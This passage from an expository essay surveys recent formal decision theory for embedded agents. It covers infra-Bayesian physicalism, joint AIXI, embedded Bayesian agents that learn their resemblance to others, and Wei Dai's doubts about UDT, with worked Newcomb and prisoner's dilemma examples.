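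A predictor makes the environment depend on the agent's policy, which the standard framework of environments and actions doesn't allow. Kosoy and Appel replace such an environment with a set of ordinary ones, one for each forecast. They add a rule that if the agent does something the forecast ruled out, she goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. The imaginary adversary wants her to do badly, so he never picks an environment where she would get there. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

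| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Nirvana is a false answer to the question of what would happen if a perfect forecast were wrong, but it does no harm because it is too good to be the worst case. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, false answers misled proof-searching agents by making the larger bill look worthless.

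The device fails when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, and therefore leaves it out. The agent never sees a full box, so she cannot contradict the forecast, even if her policy was to leave the $1,000. Her worst case is $1,000 under either policy, so she has no reason to prefer the better one. A small chance of error solves this. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who would leave the $1,000 has a 1% chance of seeing a full box after a forecast that she would take both. Leaving the $1,000 would then send her to Nirvana, and even a 1% chance of an infinite reward makes the adversary avoid this forecast. Leaving the $1,000 is therefore worth $990,010 to her and taking both is worth $11,000, as in FDT.

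An agent playing against her twin cooperates if her hypothesis is that the twin's choice matches her own, for the same reason that she takes one box. If her hypothesis leaves the twin's choice open, she defects, because defecting guarantees $1,000 and cooperating could leave her with nothing. The theory allows hypotheses that depend on her policy, but she still has to find the right one. Like AIXI, she also acts through fixed input and output channels.

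### Which computations a world runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel removed those channels from the agent's picture of the world. They present the theory as a solution to naturalized induction, which Kosoy had already tried to combine with UDT in her 2014 metric. Each hypothesis covers both what programs output and the physical state of the world. Different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms, so the designer needn't choose between atoms and quantum fields in advance.

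An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state. In the case of Yudkowsky's calculators, the agent's hypothesis might leave open whether 678 times 987 is 669,186 or 669,168. If the hypothesis also implies that the calculator in Mongolia displays whichever answer is correct, then that calculator runs the multiplication, while a rock that would be the same for either answer does not.

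If the agent is already certain of the product, no state in her hypothesis is compatible with a different answer, so even the rock passes the test. Giving the two answers ordinary probabilities doesn't help, because nearly every program then counts as running. The theory therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs, including the agent's own. This resembles Levi's view that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts, but here the reason is that she couldn't otherwise locate herself.

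The agent's action is the output of a program that the world may run in several places or nowhere. When she considers a policy, she supposes that every running copy of her program follows it. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor runs her program, the prediction changes with the policy, so she takes one box. She cooperates with an exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. A general method for finding computations in physics replaces Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, as Dai had hoped in 2014.

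The method still needs logical counterfactuals. A hypothesis has to specify what the display would show if the product were a different number, and the agent gets this from her prior. The prior thus plays the role of Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine, except that she can test such a hypothesis against evidence, at least for programs whose outputs she doesn't yet know.

The theory's monotonicity principle also restricts what an agent can want. The agent can't prefer that a computation not run. This rules out some preferences people have, such as wanting nobody to suffer, if a mind in pain is a computation. In a note added about a year after *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* appeared, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". By then she had made little progress on the theory's open problems,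 but she had found no new faults in it, and it remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

### AIXI with its own actions in the model

A smaller change to AIXI is to let its programs predict its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers had usually assumed without proof that this would fail. Their "joint AIXI" uses programs that print the whole history, including actions, instead of taking actions as input. It evaluates an action by using these programs to predict what comes next, given that the action occurred.

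When joint AIXI supposes that it takes an action, the programs that predicted that action gain weight. Its choice therefore counts as evidence about the world, and Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a kind of action-evidential decision theory, which Everitt, Leike and Hutter had defined in 2015. Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but their definition suggests how joint AIXI would approach it. A program can describe a predictor who fills the box first and an agent who then does what the predictor forecast. Given that the agent takes only that box, such a program predicts that it contains the million. AIXI can learn to take one box only if it is wrong about when the predictor fills the box, but joint AIXI doesn't need to make that mistake.

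Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's method of prediction can fail in what they call the simplest possible environment, one that repeats each action back to the agent. AIXI's own model learns that the next percept will match the action, but the joint model never becomes reliably confident of this for some sequences of actions, all of them too irregular for any computer to generate.

The fault arises because the probabilities that Solomonoff's distribution gives the next symbol can add up to less than one, since some programs stop printing. If these probabilities are divided by their total, the model learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Because this division repairs the fault, the missing probability must belong to the possibility that the sequence ends rather than to the wrong percept, which means the model fails to rule out that its experience is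 about to stop.

They don't know whether the repair also works for environments that involve chance. The theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because they chose the actions to make prediction as hard as possible, and joint AIXI might never act that way. It does show that AIXI loses guarantees when it uses a single model of itself and its world instead of keeping them apart.

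One variant still lets each hypothesis treat actions as evidence, but adjusts the hypothesis's weight only according to how well it predicts percepts. Wyeth and Hutter comment that this seems to give some weight to both CDT and EDT while judging them by CDT's standards. The variant predicts percepts at least as well as AIXI's model, up to a constant factor.

### Learning about the world from one's own choices

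Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, built a larger theory on the same idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Most of them work at Google. They wanted to understand groups of agents that learn about one another. An agent in such a group can't treat its surroundings as stable, and to predict the others well, it has to consider their predictions about it.

They use "universe" for a complete probabilistic description of what an agent does and perceives. An embedded Bayesian agent starts with a prior weight w(λ) for each universe λ. In each round she:

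1. works out ρ(e | h, a), the probability of each percept e, given her history h and the supposition that she does a;
2. does the action with the highest expected reward by these probabilities, planning ahead in the same way for later rounds;
3. updates her weights on what she did as well as on what she then perceived.

Here ρ is the weighted average of all her universes. An action is an event to which her model assigns some probability, and supposing that it occurs shifts weight towards universes in which she would do it. Unlike in UDT and FDT, she doesn't have to set the output of anything. But somebody still has to mark which symbols in the history are her actions and which are her percepts, so a fixed interface remains, much like the one Yudkowsky found in UDT.

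Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using EDT here. It allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason assumes that cooperating with a twin is correct, which causal theorists deny, and the second is a matter of convenience. Meulemans and colleagues left out FDT because it was harder to express in their framework.

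An agent's choice tells her something about the rest of the world only if her prior connects the two. Let π be her own policy in universe λ and ν the rest of that universe. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection by

S = log( w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ),

and call it the degree of structural similarity. Suppose she considers 1,000 policies equally likely and gives an even chance that the other player is her copy. A universe in which both players follow one particular policy then has a weight of about 1/2,000. If she had treated the two policies as unrelated, its weight would have been 1/1,000,000. The ratio is about 500, so S is about 9 bits.

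If S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that updates only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this condition never holds under a Solomonoff-style prior. A program that contains two copies of an agent has to describe the agent only once, so a prior that favors short programs also favors worlds where other agents resemble it.

### Cooperation without proof

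Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. An agent facing a copy of herself gets 1 more by cooperating, because the copy cooperates too. If the other player's choice is unrelated to hers, she gets 1 less by cooperating. An embedded agent therefore cooperates when she thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. With Lewis's payoffs, she would cooperate if she thought that probability was above 0.001.

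In their main example, two embedded agents play round after round without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the reward in the current round. They share a prior and break ties the same way, so they always make the same choice. Let α be the prior probability that the other player is a copy, and m the probability that a policy drawn at random from the prior would have defected in every round so far.

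The agents may begin by defecting. If they are copies, one policy explains the whole run of defections. If they are unrelated, two separate policies happened to defect every time, which becomes less likely the longer it continues. The agents switch to cooperation, permanently, as soon as

α > m / (1 + m).

When α is 10%, the agents start to cooperate once m falls below 1/9. But if policies that defect forever against a defector have 20% of the prior weight, m never falls below 0.2, so the agents never cooperate unless α is above 1/6. Whether two identical agents learn to cooperate therefore depends on α and their prior weights, and agents that never cooperate still correctly predict everything that happens.

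Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity supports a large α. They compare their agents with ordinary Bayesian agents that also cooperate, but only because they falsely believe that the environment copies their actions, when the other player actually chooses independently. AIXI learns to take one box through the same error. Meulemans and colleagues consider a high prior probability harder to justify for such an environment than for a world with two identical agents.

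This comparison favours embedded agents less than it appears to. Wyeth and Hutter call an environment that repeats the agent's action the simplest possible one, so a preference for short programs would weight it heavily. In a richer world, where the other player also has a body and a history, a copying rule would need extra instructions, and the argument from simplicity becomes stronger. The embedded agent also understands her situation better, because she can expect a copy to stop matching her once they see different things. An agent who believes in the copying rule has no reason to expect this.

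### Equilibria that allow for resemblance

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her own policy while the others keep theirs. Like CDT, this definition evaluates a player's change of policy by holding the other players' policies fixed. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is therefore never a Nash equilibrium, even between twins, because either player would gain by defecting if the other still cooperated.

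Meulemans and colleagues offer two replacements. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to her own conditional beliefs, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. Twins who each believe "my twin cooperates if and only if I do" can cooperate in such an equilibrium, because they never see evidence against this belief. An embedded equilibrium requires a shared "dependency distribution", which specifies what the others would do if an agent took an action she never takes. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if this distribution specifies that each twin would defect if the other did.

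Embedded agents who play a repeated game will provably come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they see all past moves, know their own payoffs, and have priors that give some weight to the true universe. If all the agents also use the same predictive model, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

The dependency distribution raises the problem of logical counterfactuals again. Once an agent is certain that she will cooperate, the actual world doesn't determine what her twin would do if she defected. Meulemans and colleagues have an external designer or a natural process determine it instead. A designer who trains all agents with the same parameters can reasonably say that they would all change together. Without such a history, the distribution is no easier to find than the arrows in Yudkowsky's graphs.

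The agents also need priors that include worlds containing agents like themselves. This is difficult because the agents, like AIXI, are uncomputable, so a prior over computable worlds excludes every world that contains them. MIRI researchers had dealt with this in 2015 using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let such agents reason about their equals. Meulemans and colleagues extend that method and add their own device, the reflective universal inductor. A program can query it about whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds a given number. The device answers using a weighted mixture of programs, all of which can query it too.

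The device's answers depend on programs that depend on those answers, so it isn't obvious that a consistent set of answers exists. One provably does, provided that the device may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number. Agents who use the device must share the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while agents who use reflective oracles have neither limit. No real machine could run either kind of agent. The construction nevertheless gives Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy a prior that includes her own world, which they thought she lacked, but it also makes her as unlimited as AIXI.

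### Whether EDT's difficulties return

Meulemans and colleagues require an embedded agent to give every action a probability above zero, which prevents division by zero when the agent conditions on an action. The agent's prior meets this requirement if it includes even one universe that behaves completely at random. But after the agent has avoided an action for a long time, its estimate of the results may come mostly from odd universes in which the action happened to be likely at that moment. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent with the cosmic ray has the same problem.

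Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents don't know in advance what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. An agent who takes the $5 every day because she believes the $10 bill is worthless is therefore in equilibrium. They call such beliefs dogmatic and conclude that agents need to explore. The same result holds for ordinary Bayesian agents, so evidential decision theory isn't the only cause of these equilibria. Still, their theory doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem.

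The smoking lesion objection also applies to their rule. S measures the statistical connection between the agent's policy and the rest of the world, whatever its source. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a prior could connect a policy to an environment for reasons unrelated to resemblance. If an agent's prior links smoking to cancer through a common cause, and nothing she has perceived reveals whether she has the lesion, she will refrain from smoking to avoid bad news. The rule is the action-evidential version of EDT, which Hutter and his co-authors had declined to accept as final in 2015 because of cases like the cat parasite.

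A defender could reply with the tickle defence. The agent conditions on her whole history, so if a percept records her desire to smoke, the act tells her nothing further about the lesion. This helps only when the cause produces such a percept. It also doesn't work against Soares and Fallenstein's scandal example, which they designed to avoid it. After reading the researcher's message, an embedded agent rules out every universe except those where she pays and there is no scandal, or refuses and there is one, so she pays. More experience wouldn't change her mind, since all her conditional probabilities are correct.

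The same feature helps the agent in Newcomb's problem. If her prior links her choice to the forecast, she takes one box, like any other EDT agent. If the boxes are transparent and she sees the million, she discards every universe in which the box is empty, so she takes both. For the same reason, she refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The theory embeds the agent in her world model, but unlike a UDT agent, she updates before she chooses.

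### Dai's doubts about UDT

UDT handles these last cases, but by 2023 Dai himself was "really not sure" whether it was even on the right track, as he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He thought MIRI had perhaps made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have been more interested to hear that this line of work had turned one big open problem into many.

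Some of the problems Dai raised concern what an agent values. A woman who is about to be copied may want both copies to do well, but afterwards each copy may care more about herself. Such preferences change with the agent's position, so an agent who has them will disagree with her earlier self. UDT avoids the conflict by defining utility over whole histories of the world, without singling out anyone as "me". But people do seem to have these preferences, and Dai didn't know what to do about that. UDT also treats disputes about how likely you are to be one observer or another as differences of preference. Dai asked whether this was right and where the preferences would come from.

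Other problems arise between agents. An agent who commits first can exploit an opponent who predicts her well, as in Slepnev's number game, so each has a reason to commit early. Agents who only reason about each other can face the same incentive, because the advantage goes to whoever stops thinking and commits first. Logical updatelessness is the obvious remedy, but Dai said it was unclear how to make it work.

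He also returned to an old problem for TDT, which is that a few unidentifiable CDT agents do better in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas than the TDT or UDT agents around them. Embedded Bayesian agents have the same weakness. An agent who is more than half sure she faces a copy of herself will cooperate, so a rare defector scores 3 against her, while cooperators score 2 against each other. She could learn to recognize the defector in repeated play, but not in a single game.

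Dai's list of open problems also included how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether either would lead to reasonable decisions. He knew of no definitive solution to any problem on the list. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it.

In one entry on the list, Dai asked how people are supposed to reason about their connections to other agents. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and can treat these connections as a mathematical problem, but people have no such code to read. The theory of embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues published two years later offers one answer, since these agents learn from experience how far others resemble them. But an agent that relies on correlations alone has no general way to tell whether its choice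 matches another event because both come from the same reasoning, as with a twin, or because something else causes both, as with the lesion.
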